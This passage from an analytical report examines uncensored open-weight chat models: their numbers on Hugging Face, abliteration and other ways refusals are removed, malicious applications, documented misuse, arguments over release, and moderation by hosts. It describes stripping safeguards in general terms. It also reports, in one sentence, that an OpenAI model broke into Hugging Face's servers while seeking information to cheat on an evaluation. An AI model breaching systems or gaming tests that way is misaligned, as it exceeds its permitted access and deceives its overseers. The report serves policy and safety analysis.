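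Download figures are even harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half, and they include ordinary releases such as Mistral 7B, which people download for many reasons. The repositories Sokhansanj studied had 43.1 million downloads, while a single popular Qwen model had 38.4 million. Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of separate users, and a person who runs a model on a new rented server each day may download it each time.

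### Who makes them, and from what

At least 1,055 accounts published an original model during the period 10a Labs studied, and 61% of them published only one. The 22 most prolific accounts made 31% of the originals. Sokhansanj judged from the names on the repositories that most providers were individual developers and small teams.

Makers mostly start from models that are already popular. Llama was the most common starting point in Sokhansanj's count. In 10a Labs' data, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the repositories. The share of new repositories built on Chinese models, mostly Qwen, rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability and found no sign that makers in general were seeking out Chinese models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the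 total, probably because they run on ordinary computers.

### Why a release is hard to undo

Compression makes a model smaller by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which many laptops can handle. Compression has little effect on refusals. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed models answered 68.1% of harmful prompts without a stock refusal, compared with 71.9% for the original models.

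Most people who make compressed copies don't make the originals. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that published copies, and only 24% of the makers of the originals also published copies. Some of the copiers take requests from users. If the maker deletes a model, or Hugging Face removes it, the copies remain on accounts that the maker doesn't control.

Originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but the copies were spread unevenly. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals. Without that maker, the average would be about 1.9. Many originals may have no copies, and removing one of those would make that model much harder to find.

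Copying is also concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs writes that other copies of those models still circulate but does not say how many, so it is unclear how much the removal reduced the supply. Losing one of these accounts would still affect far more files than losing a typical maker.

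Lin and colleagues searched five hosting platforms besides Hugging Face and found 3,826 of the 11,598 models they studied (33%) on at least one of them. Nobody can withdraw copies people have already downloaded, so removal mainly affects people who don't have the model yet.

### From filtered data to removed refusals

In 2023, an "uncensored" model usually meant one tuned on filtered data, like Hartford's models. Most new models with that label are finished chat models whose safety behavior has been removed, often by abliteration, which edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing.

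Abliteration has only recently become the main way to make uncensored models. By July 2025, Lin and colleagues had identified 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning and 548 made by abliteration. The first group was mixed, and most of the models in it that the researchers could trace to uncensored data had been tuned on toxic text. In November 2025, makers began using a new tool that automates abliteration. They used it for 132 of that month's new original models (55.5%) and for 54% of those in early 2026. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before November to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

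10a Labs does not give a full breakdown by technique. Over the whole period, it found no sign of which technique was used for 21% of originals, and for another 17% it could tell that the maker had used abliteration but not which tool. The true share of abliterated models in early 2026 is probably higher than 54%, because that figure covers only one tool.

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story carried by WXXI News. NCITE, a counterterrorism research group based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, says abliterated models now outnumber those with safeguards removed in other ways. The 6,000 probably include compressed copies, since 10a Labs found only 3,471 original uncensored models of every kind up to March.

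The developer of the automated tool gave the Financial Times larger figures, claiming that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models with 13 million downloads in total. If the tool's share of new originals stayed near 55%, 10a Labs' figures imply that only about 800 originals had been made with it by early March. His total may include copies or models made later, and the newspaper does not report checking it.

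Convenience probably explains the change better than results do. Lin and colleagues describe abliteration as cheaper than retraining, and it starts from a chat model that already works well. In their tests, abliterated models answered 68.0% of harmful prompts without a stock refusal, compared with 77.6% for trained or fine-tuned models. They sampled only 12 models made by each method, so the gap is uncertain.

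The change also means that researchers studying harm recognition may have to use an older release or train their own model if they need one that never had safety training.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to one of these models. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools 16%. People created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth sped up before the surge in new models, and 10a Labs links it to models becoming easier to install. Hartford's Dolphin models powered 30% of the applications.

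The researchers classified 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. They called the other 1,232 ambiguous and none harmless, even though many only process documents. The malicious category covers more than cybercrime. The dataset has only 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, so at least 145 of the malicious applications must be of other kinds.

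Lin and colleagues found a much lower share in a smaller search of the same site. Two security professionals read through 1,045 repositories and agreed on 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these, about 6%, to be malicious, and all 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling. Most of the others had benign purposes, such as document processing or voice assistance. The studies differ in dates, definitions and methods, so they can't show whether the share of malicious applications has grown.

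Makers mention sex much more often than crime when they describe their models. Lin and colleagues searched the models' tags and descriptions and matched 3,446 models to erotic role-play and 2,411 to sexual content, compared with 413 to offensive cybersecurity and 238 to hateful speech. They had collected the models partly by searching for "NSFW" (not safe for work), which must have raised the first two numbers. They call all the categories "malicious functionalities", including one for medical advice and anatomy. Adult fiction is legal in many countries, and security professionals test systems by attacking them, so these labels don't measure misuse.

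The web services in the same study were more clearly aimed at adult content. The researchers could identify the underlying models for 65 services that advertised uncensored text, and 52 of these used at least one model classified as uncensored. Of those 52 services, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. About half broke the licence of a model they used by charging for their service.

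### Commercial services

Some companies now openly sell access to uncensored models. One, which had commissioned its own version of Dolphin, charges customers by the amount of text they process. Volunteers who also copy hobbyists' models made 73 copies of that version, so it reached the public through the same channels. On GitHub, 77 applications use either the model or the company's service. Hosted access to such models was rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a large service that offers developers many companies' models.

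Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* covers a newer business, a Palo Alto start-up founded in 2025. Around the start of September 2026, the start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the original open-weight model a month earlier. The start-up advertises its version for offensive cybersecurity work and testing AI agents, tasks that other models often refuse. It claims the model's reasoning and coding abilities are unchanged, but Gizmodo cites no independent test of this.

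A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the model won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reports that customers can add their own moderation. It also reports that the company is working on preventing violence but doesn't yet have robust identity checks. A co-founder argues that defenders need to model how attackers behave. Some security firms find such services useful for advanced testing, while others would rather fine-tune existing models themselves.

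A company that runs a model on its own servers can, if it chooses, limit misuse by recording requests and cutting off customers. Nobody can do this for a model running on a private computer. But a hosted service also lets people with little technical skill use the model, because they don't have to find and run it themselves.

### Criminal services in 2023

Criminals were selling AI services before most of these models existed. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied 212 malicious services and projects from 2023. The team, which largely overlaps with that of *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 services for sale. It also found 198 free projects on two public platforms for building chatbots. The researchers counted a project only if it produced usable malicious code, a readable phishing email or a working scam page on request.

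Nearly all the free projects used jailbreak prompts on ordinary models, mostly from commercial companies such as OpenAI. The study lists five of the 14 paid services as using uncensored models, but it counts a model as uncensored if it can generate any content without intentional filtering. Two of the five ran on older OpenAI models, and a third claimed to. All three stopped working after OpenAI withdrew those models in January 2024. A service running on a downloaded model would not have depended on OpenAI.

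The market was small and partly fraudulent. The best-known service took in $28,325 in cryptocurrency in less than two months. The researchers paid for three services, including that one, and never received access. Lin and colleagues later searched three of the forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*). About 62% promoted applications. In the rest, experienced users explained how to build alternatives to the paid services. This suggests some criminals had started to run such models themselves, but 32 listings are too few to tell how many.

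### Potential and documented harm

Tests can show how a model responds to a harmful request, but to establish harm, someone must trace an injury, a theft or another crime to a person's use of the model. Few such cases are on record for uncensored models.

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times article in The Irish Times from May 2026, describes tests by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company. The Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the altered model answered questions about a poison, which the original had refused to do. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack, wrote code to steal credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Google called abliteration a known challenge for all open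 models and said that it tests its models before release.

The tests show that removing refusals takes little skill or time. The article does not say how many prompts the testers used or whether experts checked the technical answers, so it doesn't establish that the models would really help in an attack. This doubt doesn't apply to the sexual stories, because the text itself is the abusive material and does not have to be accurate.

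In CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism describes giving terrorism-related prompts to 27 models and grading nearly 2,500 responses. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

Many of the ordinary models also complied. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% warned about the danger but supplied the content anyway. Compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Someone who lies about their purpose can therefore get some of the same help from an ordinary model, which makes it harder to estimate how much extra harm a safety-removed one causes. Each prompt was tried only once,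 and persistent users might get more out of either kind of model.

The documented cases are similarly hard to attribute to particular models. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases involved at least 11 tools, but CTC Sentinel does not identify which, if any, were uncensored. WXXI News reports that people have also used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence.

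The evidence of misuse that specifically involves uncensored models is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended a tool that removes refusals to a user who wanted an AI model to make scam calls. Neither report shows that an attack or a fraud followed.

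Lin and colleagues describe a better documented case, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that ran on renamed Dolphin models. Journalists had reported that it hosted prompts describing child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts and had begun removing them, but some creators disguised theirs to get around the rules. The case is evidence of actual misuse, though the service had added its own features and prompts to the models.

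Private use leaves much less evidence, because a person can run a downloaded model offline and neither its maker nor Hugging Face receives the messages. This also applies to legitimate users, such as security researchers and police officers who simulate attacks. The small number of documented cases may mean that serious misuse is rare, or only that investigators seldom learn which model someone used.

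## Arguments for and against releasing uncensored models

Releasing a model means publishing its parameters for anyone to download. Most of the public argument concerns open-weight models in general, rather than the narrower question of uncensored ones. An aligned open-weight model also leaves its maker's control, and other people can later suppress its refusals. Dangers like these, which all open-weight models share, are not special objections to uncensored ones. Similarly, a good reason to publish open-weight models may not justify publishing one without refusals.

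### Hartford's four arguments

In his 2023 essay, Hartford gives four reasons why uncensored models should exist. He agrees that a public chatbot should resist dangerous questions, and he calls OpenAI's alignment "pretty good" for general purposes. His argument is about models that people download and run themselves. The table restates his reasons as premises and conclusions.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
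|---|---|---|
| Many cultures | People disagree about values, and no single alignment is the correct one. ChatGPT's alignment follows American popular culture and law. Every group should be able to choose. | Each group should have a model with its own alignment. |
| Legitimate work | Novelists, role-players and curious people have lawful reasons to ask for things that aligned models refuse. | These people need models that don't refuse. |
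| Ownership | People decide what their own tools do. A model on someone's computer is one of that person's tools. | The model should answer whatever its owner asks. |
| Composability | Owners should be able to add the alignment they want. They need an unaligned chat model to add it to. | Somebody has to make unaligned chat models available. |

The argument from cultures supports having many alignments rather than none. Christians and Muslims may want different answers about marriage, but few of either would want a model that helps someone poison a neighbour. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford had GPT-4 attack his essay and then defend it. GPT-4 objected that hate groups and extremists would get their own models too. Its defence was that the police should deal with extremists and that restricting the tool might suppress free speech. Hartford saw some validity on both sides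 but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

The argument for releasing uncensored models is strongest where a developer's refusals serve a government. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists need open-weight models to fight authoritarianism. An activist whose model won't discuss the ruling party has a legitimate complaint. But someone can remove those refusals, as Perplexity tried to do with r1-1776, without removing the refusals about malware.

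Hartford's main example of legitimate use is fiction with evil characters, such as *Game of Thrones*. He also cites erotic role-play, which he considers fair and legal whether or not others approve. Including harmless examples in the safety data sharply reduces false refusals, so developers can argue that better training solves the problem. But a refusal to write erotica is usually company policy, which better training won't change. A novelist who wants such scenes needs a model whose maker has a different policy. An uncensored model may be the easiest one to get, though it will also answer requests that have nothing to do with fiction.

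Hartford's point about curiosity is weaker. He writes that wanting to know how to build a bomb is completely different from building one. That is true, but the model receives the same question from curious people and from those who intend to build one. Suppose 10,000 people ask and one of them means to build a bomb. If the answer is in any library, refusing annoys 9,999 people and barely slows the other one, but if the answer is hard to find, refusing all of them may be worth the annoyance.

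Hartford's ownership of his computer supports a right to run a model on it. Publishing the model puts it on other people's computers, and a right to run something doesn't include a right to distribute it. His defenders can reply that few people are able to train a model, so without publication only experts could exercise the right. Hartford accepts that owning a tool doesn't give anyone permission to hurt people with it. He ends the essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with the output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter. The argument therefore depends on whether holding people responsible afterwards is enough protection.

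The composability argument leaves out base models, which are already public. A builder can tune one on instruction examples and any kind of safety examples together, without first making an uncensored model. A developer that prefers two stages can keep the first one private. Anthropic's researchers trained helpful-only assistants and then made them harmless, without needing to publish the first version. Hartford's best reply is that a model that already follows instructions saves small builders most of the work. However, the *DANGERLENS* results hint that alignment added later may be easier to remove. The argument also depends on owners adding some alignment, and nobody seems to have counted how many do.

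### Research and defence

Researchers and security staff sometimes have to process harmful material. Supporters of releasing capable models that don't refuse argue that if the models available to them do refuse, attackers have better tools than the people trying to stop them.

The best-known example is a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a swarm of AI agents entered part of the company's systems and moved between them over a weekend. To find out what the agents had done, the staff needed a model to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands. They first tried leading commercial models through the providers' services, but the guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

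The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running it locally also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. OpenAI later disclosed that one of its own models had found a way into Hugging Face's servers while looking for information to cheat on an evaluation.

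The episode is good evidence for keeping a capable local model, but weaker evidence for uncensored models, because GLM-5.2 worked and was an ordinary release with its maker's training intact. The commercial models may not have refused, since the block could have come from separate filters, which a provider could relax for a trusted customer. Hugging Face writes that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises choosing and checking a local model before an attack happens.

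The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* mentions other security researchers who complain that the guardrails on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 block defensive work. One objection is that a model that helps defenders without an identity check will help attackers too. SC Media reports that Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares models with their refusals removed to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. The companies arguing over open weights in 2026 disagree about whether defenders gain more than attackers, and the answer depends on the field.

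### Irreversible release

Nobody can take back a published model, and its dangers may become clear only after people have found new uses for it. The provider of a hosted model can still correct a mistake. Anthropic, for example, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

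A post by METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, proposes large safety trials about twice a year, with companies tightening their safeguards if a trial finds a problem. In the meantime, people would use models that might be somewhat riskier than anyone realised. The proposal covers only releases that companies can reverse, because a published model cannot be withdrawn if a trial finds it dangerous.

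Permanence also has an advantage, since a downloaded model keeps working, while a company can withdraw a closed one from everyone who relies on it. Published models do become outdated. People can still download the 2023 WizardLM-Uncensored models, but they are poor assistants by current standards. Models keep their original abilities, however, so one that could guide someone through making a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2036. Irreversibility is therefore a serious objection to publishing a very capable model but a minor one to publishing a small, outdated model.

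### Misuse by people with little skill

Experts can work out for themselves much of the information a model would provide, so refusals mainly hold back people without expertise. Because these people far outnumber experts, a model without refusals could add many potential offenders.

One objection to withholding uncensored models is that ordinary refusals don't hold back people with harmful aims very well. In terrorism tests published by CTC Sentinel, chatbots complied much more often when a user simply claimed to be a researcher than when a user stated a harmful purpose. Chatbots with safeguards have also caused harm without deliberate misuse, and WXXI News reports that some parents accuse them of encouraging their children to hurt themselves.

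Still, an unknown number of people give up when a model refuses, and an uncensored model would not deter them. This argument against release is strongest for harms that consist of text, such as threats, harassment and stories about child sexual abuse, because the user needs no skill after the model has written them, whereas building a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practice.

### Harm to people who did not consent

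The maker and users of an uncensored model get its benefits, while much of the harm falls on others. Suppose 10,000 people download a model and each gets £20 worth of use from it, but one of them uses it to cheat a pensioner out of £50,000. The gains total £200,000, four times the loss. The pensioner receives none of these gains and never agreed to the risk, so telling users to behave responsibly does not help her.

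Requiring consent from everyone put at risk would also rule out cars, because pedestrians don't consent to traffic. Refusals can also hurt people outside the conversation. If Hugging Face had had no local model, its customers would have waited longer to learn what the intruders took. But societies usually accept risks to strangers when they can find the person responsible and make them pay compensation. A person using a model offline leaves few traces, and no compensation would make up for an epidemic.

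### The comparison with a knife or a car

Hartford's comparison suggests that a maker shouldn't have to answer for what a buyer does with a general-purpose tool. GPT-4's counterargument was that the comparison is flawed because AI can affect the whole of society. That is vague, but there are more exact differences. Unlike a knife, a model can supply knowledge and labour that its owner lacks. For example, a fraudster who speaks no German can use a model to write 500 personal letters in fluent German. One upload can also supply any number of people, whereas each knife costs money to make.

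Cars give their drivers power they would otherwise lack, and governments respond with licences, number plates and insurance. The argument GPT-4 generated for Hartford gave driving as an example of a risky activity that society allows under rules, with drivers accountable for breaking them. A model on a private computer has no equivalent of a number plate to identify its user.

A library is a fairer comparison for an uncensored model. It lends books to anyone, and nobody expects a chemistry textbook to screen its readers. Unlike a textbook, though, a model can spot a user's mistakes and answer follow-up questions. The importance of this difference depends on how much more a person can do with the model than with the library.

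### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. For one kind of harm, a simple version is

marginal risk = (p₁ − p₀) × H

where p₁ is the probability of the harm if the developer releases the model, p₀ is the probability if they don't, and H is the size of the harm. The hard part is p₀, because would-be offenders have other tools. They can use a search engine, a base model that they tune themselves, an ordinary chatbot, or an uncensored model that somebody else has published.

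Suppose 1,000 people want to write a convincing scam email. With a search engine and copied templates, 300 of them succeed. Ordinary chatbots raise the number to 450, the uncensored models already online raise it to 480, and a new uncensored model raises it to 485. The new model adds 185 successful scammers relative to a search engine, but only 5 relative to everything already available. The base model it was tuned from makes little difference to these people, since few of them could tune one themselves.

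The second comparison is the right one for the person deciding whether to publish, but it also shrinks the benefits, because the novelist and the curious reader could have used one of the models already online. Small additions also accumulate. If six earlier models had each added 5 scammers, each maker could truthfully have said that their model added almost nothing, yet together the six would account for the whole rise from 450 to 480. A regulator looking at the whole field should therefore use the larger figure.

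Marginal risk also depends on how easily people can remove refusals themselves. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the security company Alice, told WXXI News that this once took a senior specialist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with a cheap laptop can now do it. If so, publishing an uncensored version of a capable open-weight model adds mostly convenience, because the original release already created much of the risk. This partly excuses the hobbyist who publishes the uncensored version and puts more responsibility on the original developer, who has to judge the model as if it had no refusals.

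### A biology trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons are the severe harm that people cite most often, and one trial measured how much AI models help beginners with the laboratory skills involved. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no protocols or teachers.

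The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group did better on most individual tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives success rates of 69% against 55% for growing cells and 18% against 12% for producing the virus. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, at 16% against 18%, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. None of these differences was statistically significant either, though the AI group succeeded at growing cells about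 six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the three core tasks. With so few people finishing, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks, including two less closely tied to virus-building. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

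The trial's relevance to uncensored models depends on which safeguards were removed. Its models ran without safety classifiers, but turning those off does not remove refusals learned in training. Unless the researchers also obtained special versions, the participants used models that could still refuse. This probably made little difference, because an aligned model has no reason to refuse help with growing a standard cell line.

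The models were therefore about as willing to help as uncensored ones would have been. This makes the trial a rough estimate of how much an uncensored model of similar ability could help beginners with internet access do comparable but dangerous work. It suggests the improvement is probably modest and unlikely to exceed 2.6 times. The marginal risk compared with other available models would be lower still. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold improvement in a future trial would go with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak.

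There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this estimate. Real attempts are harder than the trial, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But many participants were slow to learn what the models could do, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. METR warns in its post that trials like this may underestimate real-world help for that reason. The trial also does not measure how much AI helps trained biologists. According to *Media Monitor*, open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so the best open-weight models of autumn 2026 have probably overtaken the older models in the trial.

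*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. It reports that novices with AI models did better than people with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts, despite the models' safeguards. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, reports that refusals seemed to make little difference. If ordinary models help that much with their refusals in place, removing the refusals can't add much on those tasks. The result is a reason to worry about capable models in general, though the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that better answers on a computer lead to equal success at the bench.

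A direct test would compare an aligned model with an uncensored one on tasks that the aligned model refuses. Few ethics boards would let beginners practise such tasks, so most estimates will have to come from harmless substitutes.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The letter was a response to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American models at a much lower cost. US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of American ones, and said sanctions were possible.

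*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) counted 25 signatories to the letter on the first day. Google and OpenAI signed within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. *Cui Bono*, a blog post about the letter, counts more than 270 within two weeks.

In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that open weights lower costs, let customers keep control of their data, and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. They admit that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that many people can find and fix faults in open models,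 while closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

The letter does not mention uncensored models, and nothing in it requires them. Defenders can investigate attacks with an ordinary open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. Its signatories do include Venice, apparently the company that commissioned its own version of Dolphin.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because those planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed restricting chip sales to China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring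 safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei disagreed mainly about defence, as he doubts that wide access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even in the best case. The signatories' argument is more convincing for software, since a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly, though neither side offers measurements.

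Both sides can cite the GLM family of models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered, while *Media Monitor* reports that Anthropic described the next version, GLM-5.3, as a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it.

Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, a former White House AI official, accused Anthropic of lobbying against Chinese competitors to protect its business. Amodei denied it. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are true.

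A programmer who blogs as antirez objected that open-weight models are the smallest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory while staff test a new closed model, and he cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of how it could. He may be right about accidents, but his argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

Amodei's testing proposal would affect uncensored models unevenly. He welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, and such an exemption would probably cover most of the small ones that hobbyists publish. Testing only the aligned version of a capable open-weight model would reveal little about misuse, because people will remove its refusals. Testers would have to remove them first, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

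### Whether vetted access would do

The letter and the reply are mostly about whether developers may publish models. Developers could instead offer vetted access, providing a model only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. These people might use the model on the developer's servers or download it under an agreement not to share it. The research case for publishing uncensored models is weaker wherever one of these arrangements would serve researchers just as well.

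| Use | What the user needs | Would vetted access do? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing harmful text to train classifiers | The model's output | Yes, on the developer's servers |
| Estimating worst-case capability | A capable model and the means to retrain it | Yes, and outside testers can take part |
| Studying hidden states | The parameters, or a way to record hidden states | Mostly, though others must be able to repeat the study |
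| Investigating an attack | A capable model on the defender's own machines, immediately | Only with approval in advance and a download |
| Fiction and private use | A model at any time, without explaining why | No |

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that outside groups can test a model without a public release, as SecureBio did with the deliberately dangerous version. Training classifiers without a release is even easier, because researchers need only the text the model generates.

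Security work is harder to accommodate because a company under attack can't wait for an application to be processed, and Hugging Face wanted to keep its attacker's data on its own machines. Letting approved users download the model would solve both problems, but it would bring back a smaller risk of a release that can't be undone. If 500 approved users each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking their copy in a year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%.

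Vetted access also depends on who does the vetting. A developer might turn away its critics, its competitors, or students who aren't at a well-known university. Commercial services have an incentive to vet loosely, since they lose revenue with every customer they reject, and the start-up selling a modified GLM-5.3 launched without robust identity checks.

Research on harm recognition is probably the strongest reason to release uncensored models publicly. Other researchers can check a comparison between uncensored and aligned versions of the same base model only if they have both. The models do not need to be powerful. Releasing two 7-billion-parameter models built on an old public base model would add almost nothing to what anyone can already download, while restricting access to vetted researchers would make the experiment harder to repeat.

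## What hosts, lawmakers and developers can do after release

Most published uncensored models are on Hugging Face, so its rules are the first control after release, but removing a model's page does not remove other people's copies.

### What Hugging Face bans and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, reproduces both clauses in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, and neither mentions refusals. Someone who removes a general chat model's refusals has made it willing to write malware, along with erotica and insults, but has not clearly designed it for malware. Read literally, the second clause could cover any capable chat model, because most will write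 some malicious code if a user asks cleverly enough.

The policy also includes a clause, quoted by ConductAtlas, under which Hugging Face may moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances. Penalties range from removing content to closing accounts. When users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking the owner to make it private, disabling it, or gating it so that people must meet the owner's conditions before downloading it.

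Hugging Face's moderation depends heavily on complaints. According to its *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company wrote that it steps into disputes between users and makers only when necessary. That may work for a stolen dataset, whose owner has a reason to complain, but most people who find an uncensored chat model were looking for one, so they have little reason to report it.

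In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) looked at how the company applies its rules on cyberattacks. In July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models tagged with terms for missing safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, users who accepted conditions could still download another GLM-5.3 from the same maker with its refusals removed. Other makers' models advertised for attacks were also available, including one that its makers claim wrote working ransomware in testing. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

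One removal isn't enough to establish a rule, but it is consistent with a policy based on how makers describe their models. Makers can easily get around such a policy by choosing a blander name. A host could look for renamed models using the method of Lin and colleagues, who identified uncensored models partly by the models and datasets they were built from.

The people Stokel-Walker interviewed disagree about whether Hugging Face should remove more uncensored models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the modified models to everyone is a different matter. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals says the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". He is also working to keep his tool available if hosts start taking such models down, according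 to WXXI News.

Image models give some idea of what stricter hosting achieves. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded some of them to Hugging Face. If the 5,000 in the headline all came from that purge, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared there. Others may have moved to places nobody searched, so the purge reduced the supply by at most 90%, though it made most of the models harder to find. A purge of chat models might achieve less, because many more people have a reason to save a copy of a general chat model.

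Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the part of the site where people run models on its servers through a web page. It could check what these models produce, but seldom does. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an audit by the European non-profit AI Forensics, which asked nine popular image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so. Only 3% of all the Spaces in the audit moderated their output. Both figures concern images, and nudity is easier to check for than dangerous advice, so the figures for chat models could differ.

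eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that a security company scans model files for malicious code. The scan protects users from viruses in the files they download, but it doesn't detect whether a model will write a virus on request.

### The law on modified models

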